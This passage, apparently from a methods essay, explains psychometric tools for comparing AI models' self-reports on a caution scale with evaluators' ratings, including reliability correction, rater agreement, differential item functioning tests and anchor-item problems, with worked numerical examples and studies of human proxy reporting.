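The correction assumes that the noise in the two scores is unrelated. If GPT-4o plays both a character and its observers, shared quirks can raise the observed correlation. Dividing by 0.60 then inflates the whole correlation, including the part due to those quirks.

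The reliability estimate also has to account for the relevant kind of noise. *On the psychometric evaluation of cognitive control tasks* distinguishes internal consistency, which is how strongly items correlate with one another, from test–retest reliability, which is whether people keep their ranking from one occasion to the next. A language model's average over thirty runs of one prompt can be very stable and still change when someone rewords the prompt. A reliability estimate based on those runs would be too high, so the correction would be too small.

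Reliabilities that are too low make the corrected correlation too high. Cronbach's alpha tends to cause this error because it is a lower bound on reliability. The agreement ICC can also be too low for this correction. If the same raters score every model, a constant gap between raters lowers that ICC but does not affect the correlation. With reliabilities of 0.50 and 0.25, an observed correlation of 0.40 is corrected to 1.13. A correlation cannot exceed 1, so either an estimate is off or an assumption has failed.

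Even a sound correction for measurement error estimates the correlation between error-free scores, which nobody has. A developer who uses self-reports to predict the actual ratings still gets a correlation of 0.40, however strongly the error-free scores correlate.

### Profiles and the typical model

All the comparisons so far are across models. One can also correlate a single model's four item scores with the four scores evaluators gave it. Kenny, a psychologist who studies how accurately people judge one another, calls a correlation across people on one trait nomothetic and a correlation across traits within one person idiographic.

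In the 1950s, many psychologists studied empathy by asking a judge to predict how someone else would fill in a questionnaire and scoring how close the prediction came. Cronbach (1954), in *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*, a technical report that became a well-known article in 1955, showed that this score mixes several things. Let $d_{mi}$ be the evaluators' rating of model $m$ on item $i$ minus the model's self-report, for $N$ models and $k$ items. A bar marks an average over whichever subscripts are missing. The total squared disagreement per model splits into four parts:

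$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{m,i} d_{mi}^2 = k\bar d^2 + \frac{k}{N}\sum_m(\bar d_m-\bar d)^2 + \sum_i(\bar d_i-\bar d)^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{m,i}(d_{mi}-\bar d_m-\bar d_i+\bar d)^2$$

In order, Cronbach's names for them are:

- elevation, the gap between the two sources' overall means
- differential elevation, errors about which models have high totals
- stereotype accuracy, errors about which items get high scores from models in general
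- differential accuracy, errors about which models are unusual on which items

Only differential elevation and differential accuracy concern what distinguishes one model from another. A judge can do well on elevation by using the same part of the scale as everyone else. Cronbach cites a study by Lorge and Diamond in which judges estimated how many people would pass each item of an ability test. Across items, the estimates correlated with the real figures at 0.73 for the best judges and 0.56 for the poorest. After all the judges had learned the true difficulty of a few items, the correlations were 0.77 and 0.73. The good judges had differed from the poor ones mostly in their general sense of how hard such items are.

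The same thing can make a model look self-aware. Suppose that chatbots in general warn a lot and keep to their instructions, but seldom decline ambiguous requests or ask before acting, and that both sources reflect this:

| | A (declines) | B (warns) | C (asks) | D (keeps to instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all models, either source | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| One model's self-report | 2.5 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
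| Evaluators' ratings of that model | 1.5 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

The model's self-report correlates 0.72 with its ratings, but subtracting the average chatbot's profile from both changes the correlation to −1. The self-report becomes +0.5, −0.5, −0.5, +0.5, and the ratings become −0.5, +0.5, +0.5, −0.5. The self-report therefore gets the direction of every difference between the model and the average chatbot wrong. It also correlates more strongly with the average chatbot's profile (0.93) than with the model's own ratings.

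The average profile can reflect what sounds good as well as what is common. A model that has learned to describe itself favourably and generous evaluators will both give high scores to items about desirable conduct. Researchers should therefore subtract each source's average profile before correlating. A rougher check is to compare each model's self-report with the ratings of a different model. If mismatched pairs correlate about as well as matched ones, the self-reports contain little information about the individual models.

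### Two evaluations with low agreement

Evaluators also have to agree with one another before their ratings can serve as a standard. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to score 360 responses to invented mental-health messages, 90 each from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. The psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes, then used a detailed rubric to score eight qualities from 1 to 5. The agreement ICC for a single rater ranged from 0.087 to 0.295.

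Agreement was lowest for "boundaries", meaning how clearly the response explains the AI's limits and advises professional help. Expert C gave a 2 to 92% of all responses, including 163 of the 170 (96%) that Expert A scored 4 and about 89% of the rest. The 96% therefore mostly reflects how often Expert C gave a 2 overall. Expert C said in an interview that a high grade required an explicit reminder to the user that the response came from an AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if a response did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

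Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.203, which Jafari and colleagues interpret as a sign that when one expert scored high, the others scored low. However, the ICC was small but positive, at 0.087 (95% interval 0.051 to 0.123), and it can be positive only if the experts' scores rise and fall together on average. The experts' mean scores were 3.82, 3.54 and 2.13, and differences that large can make alpha negative by themselves, as they do for the strict panel.

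Jafari and colleagues argue that the experts hold coherent but incompatible clinical philosophies. The interviews support this for boundaries, where the two standards are easy to state, but the other evidence is weaker. The researchers interpret Expert C's high scores on the harm items (4.73 and 4.78) as a sign that this expert saw more danger in the responses. But the rubric defines 5 as no foreseeable harm, so Expert C actually rated the responses as safer than the other two experts did. Each expert also scored each response only once, so nobody can tell how much of the disagreement comes from individual experts scoring inconsistently.

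The gap affects a comparison with self-reports most when different evaluators rate different models. If all three experts rate every model, Expert C's severity lowers every model's average about equally, so the ranking stays the same. But if Expert C rates mostly one model, that model will appear to have poor boundaries.

*Towards an Evaluation Methodology for AI in Second Language Education* (Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) describes the development of L2-Bench, a set of tasks for testing how well AI systems support language teaching. In a pilot, 39 postgraduates reviewed 325 tasks and rated, among other things, whether each task's scoring criteria could be used to distinguish good responses from poor ones. They did not rate the AI's answers. For the competency "Giving Feedback", Cronbach's alpha was 0.76 and Krippendorff's alpha was −0.01.

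Edgell and colleagues conclude that the tasks measure one coherent thing and that the raters apply different standards to it. The raters do seem to apply different standards, but it doesn't follow that the tasks measure one thing. The analysis treats the tasks as items and the raters as respondents, so Cronbach's alpha rises when some raters are generous on every task and others are harsh on every task. It counts those differences between raters as signal, while Krippendorff's alpha counts them as disagreement. If three raters score three tasks 5, 5, 5; 4, 4, 4; and 3, 3, 3, Cronbach's alpha is 1 and Krippendorff's alpha is −0.33, whatever the tasks are about.

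The raters skipped 57% of the possible ratings, and Edgell and colleagues filled the gaps with averages, which they acknowledge may have raised Cronbach's alpha. Most scores were 4 or 5, so little disagreement would be expected by chance, which lowers Krippendorff's alpha.

### Why agreement does not settle the question

Two sources can measure the same construct and still agree poorly. Suppose self-reports and ratings reflect the same latent level, but the ratings have a reliability of only 0.15 because each model gets a few ratings from raters like those psychiatrists. If the self-reports have a reliability of 0.90, the expected correlation is $\sqrt{0.90 \times 0.15}$, or 0.37. It would be even lower in a sample of models that are all about equally cautious. A constant gap, as with the strict panel, can make absolute agreement very low without changing which construct is measured.

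Measures of different constructs can also agree closely. In most adults, arm span and height are within a few centimetres of each other, so measuring both in a group of young people would give a high correlation, a small mean difference and a high agreement ICC. They are still different lengths, because height shrinks with age as the spine compresses while arm span stays nearly the same, but a sample without old people would not show this difference. *Robust Permutation Test of Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Assessing Agreement* describes the ICC as suitable when someone measures the same quantity several times. Using the ICC therefore assumes that the measurements are of the same quantity, so a high value cannot prove that they are.

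For AI systems, close totals are no better evidence that self-reports and evaluators' ratings measure the same construct. Learned self-description and a habit of adding warnings could produce matching totals in every model tested so far. Item scores allow a more specific test of whether each item works the same way in self-reports and ratings.

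## Testing items one by one for differential functioning

Suppose that 85 of 100 models agree with item A, "I tend to decline ambiguous requests", while evaluators agree with it for only 61 of them. The self-reports might place these models higher on caution in general, in which case the other three items should show similar gaps, or the gap might be specific to item A. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by comparing only self-reports and ratings with the same latent level of caution. If the two sources still tend to score the item differently, it has differential item functioning (DIF).

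*Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026) reviews the methods for finding DIF. Many of these come from educational testing, where the groups are populations such as native and non-native speakers. For AI self-reports, the grouping variable is the source of the scores. Each model contributes one record to the self-report group, with the four scores it gave itself, and one to the evaluator group, with the four scores evaluators gave it.

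### Uniform DIF, non-uniform DIF and differences in level

DIF is uniform if the sources differ by the same amount at every level of the latent trait. In the measurement model, this means equal loadings and different intercepts. On item B, the intercept is 2.9 for the strict evaluators and 3.5 for the self-report, so the evaluators score the item 0.6 points lower at any level of caution.

DIF is non-uniform if the gap between the two sources' expected scores changes with the latent level, which happens when the loadings differ. Suppose both sources have an intercept of 3.5 on item B, but the loading is 0.5 in the self-report and only 0.1 in the ratings, because the transcripts contain few risks. One unit above average, the expected scores are 4.0 from the model and 3.6 from evaluators. One unit below average, they are 3.0 and 3.4, so the gap reverses.

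Self-reports and ratings can have different agreement rates on an item with no DIF, simply because their overall levels differ. Suppose that in both sources, a record with a high total has a 90% chance of agreement with item A and a record with a low total has a 50% chance. If 80 of the 100 self-reports have high totals but only 20 of the 100 ratings do, the overall agreement rates are 82% for self-reports and 58% for ratings. The gap is again 24 percentage points, but item A works the same way in both sources.

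Two groups taking an exam can differ in mean level because they consist of different people. Self-reports and ratings describe the same models, so a difference between their means can't be due to one set of models being more cautious. A DIF test only finds items that depart from the general pattern, so, like a test of scalar invariance, it can't explain such a difference.

### The Mantel–Haenszel test

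The Mantel–Haenszel test sorts records into strata with similar totals and compares the sources within each stratum. Its basic form needs a yes or no answer, so let a score of 4 or 5 on item A count as yes and anything lower as no. Here are invented results for the 100 models:

| Stratum | Self-report: yes | Self-report: no | Evaluators: yes | Evaluators: no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low totals | 40 | 10 | 25 | 25 |
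| High totals | 45 | 5 | 36 | 14 |

In the low stratum, the odds of a yes are 40 to 10 in the self-reports and 25 to 25 in the ratings, which gives an odds ratio of 4. In the high stratum the odds ratio is 3.5. The test combines them into a common odds ratio,

$$\hat\alpha_{\text{MH}} = \frac{\sum_m A_m D_m / N_m}{\sum_m B_m C_m / N_m}$$

where $A_m$ and $B_m$ are the self-reports in stratum $m$ with a yes and a no, $C_m$ and $D_m$ are the same counts for the ratings, and $N_m$ is the number of records. For item A this is (10 + 6.3)/(2.5 + 1.8), or about 3.8. At similar totals, the odds of a yes are nearly four times as high when the model is describing itself.

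To check whether chance could explain this, the test compares the number of yeses in the self-reports with the number expected if source made no difference:

$$\chi^2_{\text{MH}} = \frac{\left(\left|\sum_m A_m - \sum_m E(A_m)\right| - 0.5\right)^2}{\sum_m \text{Var}(A_m)}$$

The observed number is 85, and the expected number is 73. The statistic is 13.7 with one degree of freedom, which gives a p-value of about 0.0002. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is 1.9 to 7.6.

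The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which develops large American exams, converts the odds ratio to its delta scale by multiplying the ratio's natural logarithm by −2.35. Item A gets −3.1, and the minus sign means that evaluators agree with it less readily. ETS treats absolute values below 1 as negligible and values of at least 1.5 as large if they are also significantly greater than 1. Item A meets both conditions for a large value.

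This test can miss non-uniform DIF. If the odds ratio were 4 in one stratum and 1/4 in the other, the common odds ratio could be close to 1. Wide strata can also make part of a difference in level look like DIF. This would happen if most self-reports in the high stratum were near its top and most ratings near its bottom.

### Ordinal logistic regression

Regression avoids strata and can use all five answers. For one item, with total $T$ and with source $S$ coded 0 for self-reports and 1 for ratings, the full model is

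$$\text{logit}\,P(x \ge k) = \alpha_k + \beta_1 T + \beta_2 S + \beta_3\,(T \times S)$$

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, and the model has one constant $\alpha_k$ for each step between neighbouring answers. A researcher fits three versions: the first with only the total, the second with source added, and the third with the interaction as well. If the second fits significantly better than the first, that is evidence of uniform DIF. If the third fits significantly better than the second, the gap between sources depends on the total and the DIF is non-uniform.

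With thousands of records, even a trivial gap is statistically significant, so researchers also measure how much the fit improves, commonly by the change in McFadden's $R^2$. This is $1 - \ell/\ell_0$, where $\ell$ is the log-likelihood of the model and $\ell_0$ that of a model without predictors. For item A, with the stratum in place of the total, adding source raises $R^2$ by 0.067, and adding the interaction raises it by only about 0.0001. The data support a uniform shift, but the interaction coefficient of 0.13 has a standard error of 0.73, which is too large to rule out substantial non-uniform DIF.

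How large a change in $R^2$ should count is partly a matter of convention. Schalet, Kaat and colleagues, in *Proceedings of the 4th Annual PROMIS® Health Organization Conference* (2018), give 0.02 as the usual threshold for PROMIS, a set of health questionnaires. They also simulated 1,000 data sets without DIF to see how much $R^2$ rises by chance. *Assessing the effect of child’s gender on their father–mother perception*, which compares children's answers about their own quality of life with their parents' answers, shows that the two approaches can disagree. For mothers and daughters, adding source (whether the mother or the daughter answered) to the model for "feel angry" raised $R^2$ by 0.0115. This was below the 0.02 threshold but above the 0.0040 threshold from simulations without DIF, so the effect was small but well beyond what chance would produce.

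### The likelihood-ratio test in a graded response model

The total is only a noisy stand-in for the latent level. Item response theory estimates the latent level and the item's properties together. For items with ordered answers, a common choice is the graded response model:

$$P(x_{is} \ge k \mid \theta) = \frac{1}{1+\exp[-a_{is}(\theta - b_{iks})]}$$

The slope $a$ corresponds to a factor loading. Each threshold $b_k$ is the latent level at which a score of $k$ or higher becomes more likely than not. An item with five possible answers has one slope and four thresholds. DIF is uniform when the thresholds differ between the sources and non-uniform when the slope differs.

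To test item A, a researcher first fits a compact model, in which both sources have the same slope and thresholds on every item. An augmented model then lets item A have separate values in each source. Twice the difference in log-likelihood,

$$G^2 = 2\,(\ell_{\text{augmented}} - \ell_{\text{compact}})$$

approximately follows a chi-square distribution if item A has no DIF. Its five degrees of freedom correspond to the five parameters that the augmented model sets free. If $G^2$ is significant, separate tests of the slope and the thresholds show which kind of DIF is present. The size of the DIF is easiest to understand as the difference in expected item score between the sources, drawn as a curve over θ.

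This model needs answers in every category. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) fit it to LLM judges in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* and point out that a judge that gives only scores of 3, 4 and 5 yields two thresholds, while one that uses the whole scale yields four, so their parameters are hard to compare. The same difficulty arises if AI systems never rate their own caution 1 or 2 but evaluators sometimes do.

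### Correcting for many tests

A questionnaire with 23 items needs at least 23 tests. If no item has DIF and the tests are independent, a 5% significance level gives a 69% chance of at least one false alarm. Dividing 5% by the number of tests (the Bonferroni correction) prevents most false alarms, but the tests then miss many items that do have DIF.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged items. It sorts the $K$ p-values from smallest to largest, compares the $i$-th with a threshold of $0.05\,i/K$, and flags every item up to the last one whose p-value is at or below its threshold. If items A to D had p-values of 0.001, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.600, the thresholds would be 0.0125, 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.05. The procedure would flag A, B and C, while Bonferroni would flag only A.

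*Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning* warns that when an uncorrected analysis flags only about 5% of the items, many of those flags could be false. Stricter thresholds remove some of the false flags but also miss items that do have differential functioning.

### What the total hides

The strict panel in the previous section gave every model a total four points lower than the model gave itself. Suppose it did this by scoring each of the four items one point lower. A model that gives itself four 4s then gets four 3s from the panel. A DIF test compares this rating, which totals 12, with self-reports that also total 12, and those consist of 3s as well. The item scores match, so no item shows DIF even though the panel scored every item lower.

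Partial shifts distort the results too. If all four items reflect caution equally and $d_i$ is the true shift on item $i$, a comparison at equal totals finds a shift of

$$d_i - \bar d$$

where $\bar d$ is the average shift over all the items. The apparent shifts always add up to zero, because records with equal totals can't differ in the same direction on every item.

| Items that evaluators score one point lower | A | B | C | D |
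|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | −0.75 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| A, B and C | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.75 |
| All four | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, item D appears to have by far the largest DIF, although it's the only item that both sources score alike. Some researchers match on the sum of the other items, which changes the size of the DIF estimates but not their pattern.

The usual solution is to match only on anchor items, which the researcher assumes to be free of DIF. With D as the anchor, the second row becomes −1, −1, −1 and 0, which is correct, but with A as the anchor it becomes 0, 0, 0 and +1. The data fit both versions equally well. *DIF Analysis with Unknown Groups and Anchor Items* (2023) calls detecting DIF without known anchors an ill-posed problem, because the latent construct isn't identified without a further assumption.

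Graded response models have the same difficulty. Choi and colleagues estimate how good each response is according to a judge and according to people, and interpret a difference between the two distributions as possible leniency or strictness. But the model assumes quality is centred on zero. If the judge's scores and the human scores are fitted separately, a judge that is one point stricter about everything should mostly get higher thresholds, with little change in estimated quality.

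### Purification and its alternatives

Researchers who don't know which items are sound often use the data to choose anchors. They test every item with all the others as anchors, remove the flagged ones from the anchor set, and repeat until no remaining anchor is flagged. Then they test the removed items again against the remaining anchors, which can clear an item that was flagged only because of a faulty anchor.

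Purification depends on most items being free of DIF. If evaluators score items A, B and C one point lower but not D, the procedure flags and removes D first. It then finds that the other three agree and keeps those shifted items as anchors. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) adds that stepwise selection can't guarantee anchors free of DIF, and that the later tests may not keep to their stated false-alarm rate because the anchors were chosen from the same data.

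Another approach estimates the shift $\gamma_i$ of every item at once, with a penalty on the size of the shifts:

$$\min\Big(-\ell + \eta \sum_i |\gamma_i|\Big)$$

The constant $\eta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Among solutions that fit equally well, the penalty favors the one with the smallest total shift. In the example, the absolute values of the shifts −1, −1, −1 and 0 add up to 3, while those of 0, 0, 0 and +1 add up to 1, so this method also flags item D. The penalty avoids a long series of selection steps, but it also assumes that only a few items have DIF.

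That assumption is doubtful for AI self-reports, because training a model to describe itself as careful would probably raise its scores on all four items. Wallin and Huang list identification without anchors as an open problem when DIF is widespread.

If researchers can't justify any item as the anchor, they may still be able to compare items with each other. The shift on A is one point lower than the shift on D whether the true shifts on A, B, C and D are −1, −1, −1 and 0 or 0, 0, 0 and +1. Researchers can therefore conclude that A and D work differently relative to each other without claiming to know which one shifted. With only four items, it's also easy to run the analysis with each item as the anchor and report which findings hold whichever anchor is used.

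Matching on something outside the questionnaire is better still. A developer could send every model the same 50 ambiguous requests and count how many each one declines. If models that decline half of them tend to give themselves a 4 on item A and get a 3 from evaluators, that gap doesn't depend on any other item. The developer can then see how both sources use the answer scale for a known rate of refusal. This method works only for behaviour that someone can count, and the evaluators would have to see a fair sample of the same requests.

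### Two records of the same model

The standard tests assume that, once the latent level is fixed, one record provides no information about another. A self-report and a rating of the same model can violate this assumption. If a model declines ambiguous requests much more often than expected from its general caution, both sources may give it a high score on item A, so the two scores remain related after matching.

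For $n$ models, the variance of the average gap between the sources is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{self}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{eval}}^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_{\text{self}}\,\sigma_{\text{eval}}}{n}$$

where the σ's are standard deviations after matching and ρ is the correlation that remains. The standard tests set ρ to zero. With equal standard deviations and a ρ of 0.5, the true standard error is only 71% of the one they use, so they can miss a real shift.

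Repeated runs cause the opposite error, because counting each run as a new respondent makes one model's habits look like strong evidence about models in general. Ratings cluster in a similar way when one evaluator scores many models.

One repair is to add a random effect to the regression, a term $u_j$ that every record of model $j$ shares:

$$\text{logit}\,P(x_{js} \ge k) = \alpha_k + \beta_1 T_{js} + \beta_2 S + \beta_3\,(T_{js} \times S) + u_j$$

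The model estimates how much $u_j$ varies between systems and adjusts the standard errors accordingly. If the same evaluators rate several systems, the model also needs a random effect for evaluators.

The other repair puts both questionnaires into one measurement model. Each system then has eight item scores and two latent levels, one for the self-report and one for the ratings, which are free to correlate. The errors of matching items can correlate too:

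$$\text{Cov}(\varepsilon_{ij,\text{self}},\, \varepsilon_{ij,\text{eval}}) = \psi_i$$

Here $\psi_A$ captures whatever makes both sources score an AI model unusually high or low on item A. To test for DIF, the researcher constrains an item's loading or intercept to be equal in both sources and checks how much worse the statistical model fits. This design suits a study with one averaged self-report and one averaged rating per AI model. It also separates the correlation between the latent levels from the match between item parameters.

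*Analyzing differences between parent- and self-report measures with a latent space approach* (Go, Jeon and colleagues, 2022) deals with dependence in a third way. It compares questionnaires about children's behavioural and emotional problems by placing items and respondents on an estimated map, which shows relations between them that a single latent level would miss.

### Children and parents, patients and carers

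Health researchers often need a parent or carer to answer for someone else, so they have tested for DIF between the two sources. In *Assessing Whether Parents and Children Perceive the Meaning of the Items*, Jafari, Bagheri and colleagues (2013) gave a 23-item quality-of-life questionnaire to 938 Iranian schoolchildren and their parents. They tested for DIF using the graded response model with purification and the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

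Eight items had DIF, which was uniform in five and non-uniform in three. For "hard to lift something heavy", the slopes were almost equal (0.90 for children and 0.88 for parents), but all the parents' thresholds were lower. At a latent level of 0, these parameters give a child a 28% chance of answering "never a problem" and a parent a 39% chance. The difference is reversed for "hard to take a bath or shower", where the chances are 92% for children and 80% for parents. "Low energy" had non-uniform DIF, because the children's answers depended more strongly on their quality of life (a slope of 1.15, against 0.72 for parents).

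Jafari, Bagheri and colleagues note that earlier work had predicted better agreement on physical health because parents can observe it. Yet four of the eight physical items had DIF, while none of the five social items did. So even when an outsider can see a behaviour, the two sources may not use the answer scale in the same way. This is relevant to the caution items, which all describe observable behaviour.

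The flagged items also vary from study to study. An American analysis of children with chronic conditions found DIF in seven items of the same questionnaire, but only two of them, lifting something heavy and taking a bath, were among the eight flagged in Iran. A Chinese analysis of healthy children supported using child and parent reports interchangeably. The samples, translations and statistical methods all differed. The Iranian analysis also treated children and parents as separate groups, without modelling the pairing between each child and their parent.

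*Proxy reporting of health-related quality of life for people with dementia* (Smith, Hendriks and colleagues, 2020) compared 1,434 patients at British memory clinics with 1,030 family carers. Patients and carers filled in different questionnaires, and the analysis used 12 items that appeared in both. The researchers stacked both sets of records, used the shared items to link the questionnaires, and fitted a Rasch model, in which all items have the same slope. Three items had uniform differential item functioning (DIF) between patients and carers: feeling sad, worry about forgetting recent events, and worry about difficulty making decisions. No item had non-uniform DIF.

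Smith and colleagues conclude that patients and carers report on the same construct, and they publish a table for converting carers' scores to patients' scores. The evidence for a common scale is weaker than this suggests, because all three items with DIF were among the 12 that linked the questionnaires. The researchers also tested whether the patients' items and the carers' items gave each respondent different scores. The two scores differed for only 11 respondents, but both sets contained the 12 shared items, which makes a difference harder to find.

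Even a sound common scale would show only that the item parameters match. Smith and colleagues cite estimates that agreement between patients and carers is moderate at best. They also describe earlier interviews in which patients compared themselves with other people their age, while carers compared patients with their former selves. Evaluators might similarly compare a model with other chatbots, and the model's self-report might involve no comparison.

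The gap between clinicians' ratings and patients' self-reports can depend on symptom severity. *Application of a Bayesian graded response model to characterize areas of disagreement* (Atkinson, Reeve and colleagues, 2018) compared how 940 cancer patients and their clinicians graded 13 symptoms. For fatigue, the two agreed fairly well at low levels, but clinicians graded about one point lower than patients when fatigue was one standard deviation above average and almost two points lower at two standard deviations. This pattern resembles non-uniform DIF. The weighted kappa of 0.25 for fatigue showed that agreement was low, but not where on the scale the ratings differed.

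Part of that pattern may come from the design. Patients answered two or three questions about each symptom and clinicians gave one grade, so the patients' answers had more influence on the estimated latent level. The labels also differ. A clinician's grade of 3 can mean that a symptom requires medical intervention, while a patient's 3 means only "severe". Atkinson and colleagues assumed, without testing it, that the ratings were independent at a given latent level.

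De Los Reyes, Tyrell and colleagues (2022) oppose using invariance tests to detect discrepancies between informants on young people's mental health in *Conceptual, methodological, and measurement factors that disqualify use of measurement invariance techniques*. A child may behave differently at home and at school, so an item that differs between a parent and a teacher could contain information about those settings. Similarly, a model might ask before acting in a chat but not when it works alone with tools. If evaluators read only transcripts of the model working alone, item C could show DIF even though both sources are accurate about the situations they describe. DIF is therefore a reason to investigate an item before deciding whether to drop it.

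### Students and chatbots

A few researchers have applied these methods to language models, mostly to compare models with people. In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (2026), Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues used a 22-item chemistry test that 931 students had taken and a 40-item mathematics section from a university entrance exam with over 4,800 test-takers. They had six chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic take each test 20 times. They then ran a Mantel–Haenszel test and a logistic regression on each item, matching test-takers on how many of the other items they answered correctly.

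The Mantel–Haenszel test flagged 17 of the chemistry items and 29 of the mathematics items. The regression, which also required $R^2$ to rise by at least 0.035, flagged ten in each subject. Experts who examined the flagged chemistry items thought the chatbots did relatively well at applying formal rules and relatively badly at interpreting diagrams and subtle wording. But the experts already knew which group each item favoured, and they didn't examine any unflagged items for comparison.

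The regression and the Mantel–Haenszel method give opposite directions for all 20 items that the regression flagged. On chemistry item 6, 92% of students and 48% of chatbot runs were correct. The regression shows the item favouring students, but the Mantel–Haenszel results list it as favouring chatbots. Zeinfeld and colleagues interpret such reversals as showing what matching on ability can reveal, and they attribute the disagreement between the methods partly to noise, but noise would not reverse every item. Both groups had similar overall scores on the chemistry test, so a reversed label in the Mantel–Haenszel results is a more likely explanation.

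To estimate the false-alarm rate, the researchers replaced the chatbots with random students 50 times and repeated both tests. The regression flagged no mathematics items in any run, but it flagged three chemistry items more than 10% of the time. All three correlated weakly with the rest of the test, so Zeinfeld and colleagues recommended the regression for items that correlate at 0.20 or more with the others. However, the check used independent students, while the 120 chatbot records came from six systems, so it can't show how often the method raises false alarms when 20 records share one chatbot's response patterns.

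### A human scale with a model's answers

Song and Hong (2026), in *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, compared people with a model on a self-report questionnaire. Its 14 items ask how well respondents can do tasks on a computer or mobile device without help, with four answers from "not at all" to "very much". The researchers fitted a Rasch rating scale model to 6,245 Korean adults:

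$$\ln\frac{P(x_i = k)}{P(x_i = k-1)} = \theta - \delta_i - \tau_k$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the difficulty of item $i$, and $\tau_k$, which is the same for all items, is the extra difficulty of moving up to answer $k$. One model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, then answered as 1,300 invented people whose age, education, region and sex matched the population.

On the seven computer items, people chose the lowest answer 21.5% of the time, while the AI model chose it 0.18% of the time (16 of 9,100 answers) and never on three of the items. When Song and Hong tried to fit the four-category statistical model to the AI model's answers alone, the calculation didn't converge. It did converge for the mobile items, but the lowest threshold was −14.7, compared with −2.25 for people. Cronbach's alpha didn't reveal the problem, since it was 0.94 for the AI model and 0.97 for people on the computer items.

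With the human thresholds held fixed, the two items about scanning for malware were 1.8 logits harder for the model than for people, relative to the other items. This amounts to uniform differential item functioning (DIF). At the same level of skill, the model's odds of choosing the higher of two neighbouring answers on these items were about one-sixth of a person's.

A follow-up suggests that missing information about the characters explains only part of the gap. Song and Hong told the model that 25 of its characters had not used the internet in the past month. For these characters, the model gave the lowest answer to 17% of the computer items and the second-lowest to 75%. The 374 people who reported the same thing gave the lowest answer 78% of the time. There were few characters and the study covers only one model, but this comparison matches respondents on a stated fact instead of on their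 other answers. Reversing the order of the answers barely changed how often the model used the lowest one.

If models also avoid the lowest answer when they describe themselves, and evaluators don't, every item on the caution scale could have a shifted lower threshold. A test that matches self-reports and evaluators' ratings on total score would miss much of that shift.

### The missing comparison

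No published study appears to have tested for differential item functioning between an AI system's self-report and evaluators' ratings of the same system. Contreras's data don't allow such a test, because the evaluators never scored the self-report items. Huang and Hadfi's matching questionnaires would allow one, although GPT-4o wrote both sets of answers. That test could therefore show whether the items work differently when the model describes its own character than when it describes someone else's, but not whether independent evaluators use the items as the model does.

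## How equal totals can hide different items

Without item-level tests, researchers can only compare totals, which can match even when the self-reports and the evaluators' ratings differ on every item. Suppose three models rate themselves on the caution scale and evaluators rate the same models on it. Each score is an average over several runs or raters, so half points can occur.

| Model | Source | A (declines) | B (warns) | C (asks) | D (keeps to instructions) | Total |
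|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Self-report | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 12 |
| Low | Evaluators | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 12 |
| Middle | Self-report | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 14 |
| Middle | Evaluators | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 14 |
| High | Self-report | 5.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 16 |
| High | Evaluators | 3.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 16 |

The totals agree perfectly. Their correlation and both ICCs are 1, and the mean difference and limits of agreement are 0. But on each item the two sources differ by two points, half the width of the answer scale. In the self-reports, the models score much higher on declining and warning than on asking first and keeping to their instructions. The evaluators' ratings show the opposite pattern.

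Several checks on the items also miss this. On every item, self-reports and ratings correlate at 1 across the three models, because both rise by half a point from one model to the next. Cronbach's alpha is 1 in each source. Subtracting each source's average profile removes the disagreement, because the disagreement is the same for all three models. That correction can help show whether a model's self-reports reflect how it differs from other models, but it can't show whether the items work the same way in both sources. The uncorrected correlation between one model's four self-reported scores and its four ratings is −1, which does reveal the problem.

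Whether the totals agree also depends on which items are on the scale. With only A and B, the middle model scores 9 in the self-report and 5 in the ratings. With only C and D, it scores 5 and 9. Each of the other four pairs combines an item that evaluators score lower than the model does with one they score higher, so both totals are 7.

### Differential test functioning

Differential test functioning (DTF) is a difference between the sources' expected totals at the same latent level. Oshima and Morris (2008), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Raju’s Differential Functioning of Items and Tests*, explain a framework by the psychometrician Nambury Raju that connects DTF to the DIF of single items. Let $d_i(\theta)$ be the expected rating on item $i$ minus the expected self-report at latent level θ, and let $D(\theta)$ be the sum of these gaps over all items. Then

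$$\text{NCDIF}_i = E[d_i^2] \qquad \text{CDIF}_i = E[d_i D] \qquad \text{DTF} = E[D^2]$$

where $E$ is an average over the latent levels in one source, here the ratings. NCDIF stands for noncompensatory DIF. It squares the gap on one item, so positive and negative gaps can't cancel. CDIF, or compensatory DIF, multiplies the item's gap by the gap in the total, so it depends on what the other items do. The CDIF values of all the items add up to the DTF.

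In the table above, the gaps are −2, −2, +2 and +2 at every level. Each item has an NCDIF of 4, but $D$ is 0, so every CDIF and the DTF are 0.

CDIF is most useful when the gaps only partly cancel. If the gaps for items A to D are −2, −2, +2 and 0, the evaluators' total is two points lower and the DTF is 4. The CDIF values are 4 for A, 4 for B, −4 for C and 0 for D. Dropping A would lower the DTF to 0, while dropping C would raise it to 16, although A and C have the same NCDIF. A developer who removed the items with the largest NCDIF one at a time could therefore increase the DTF.

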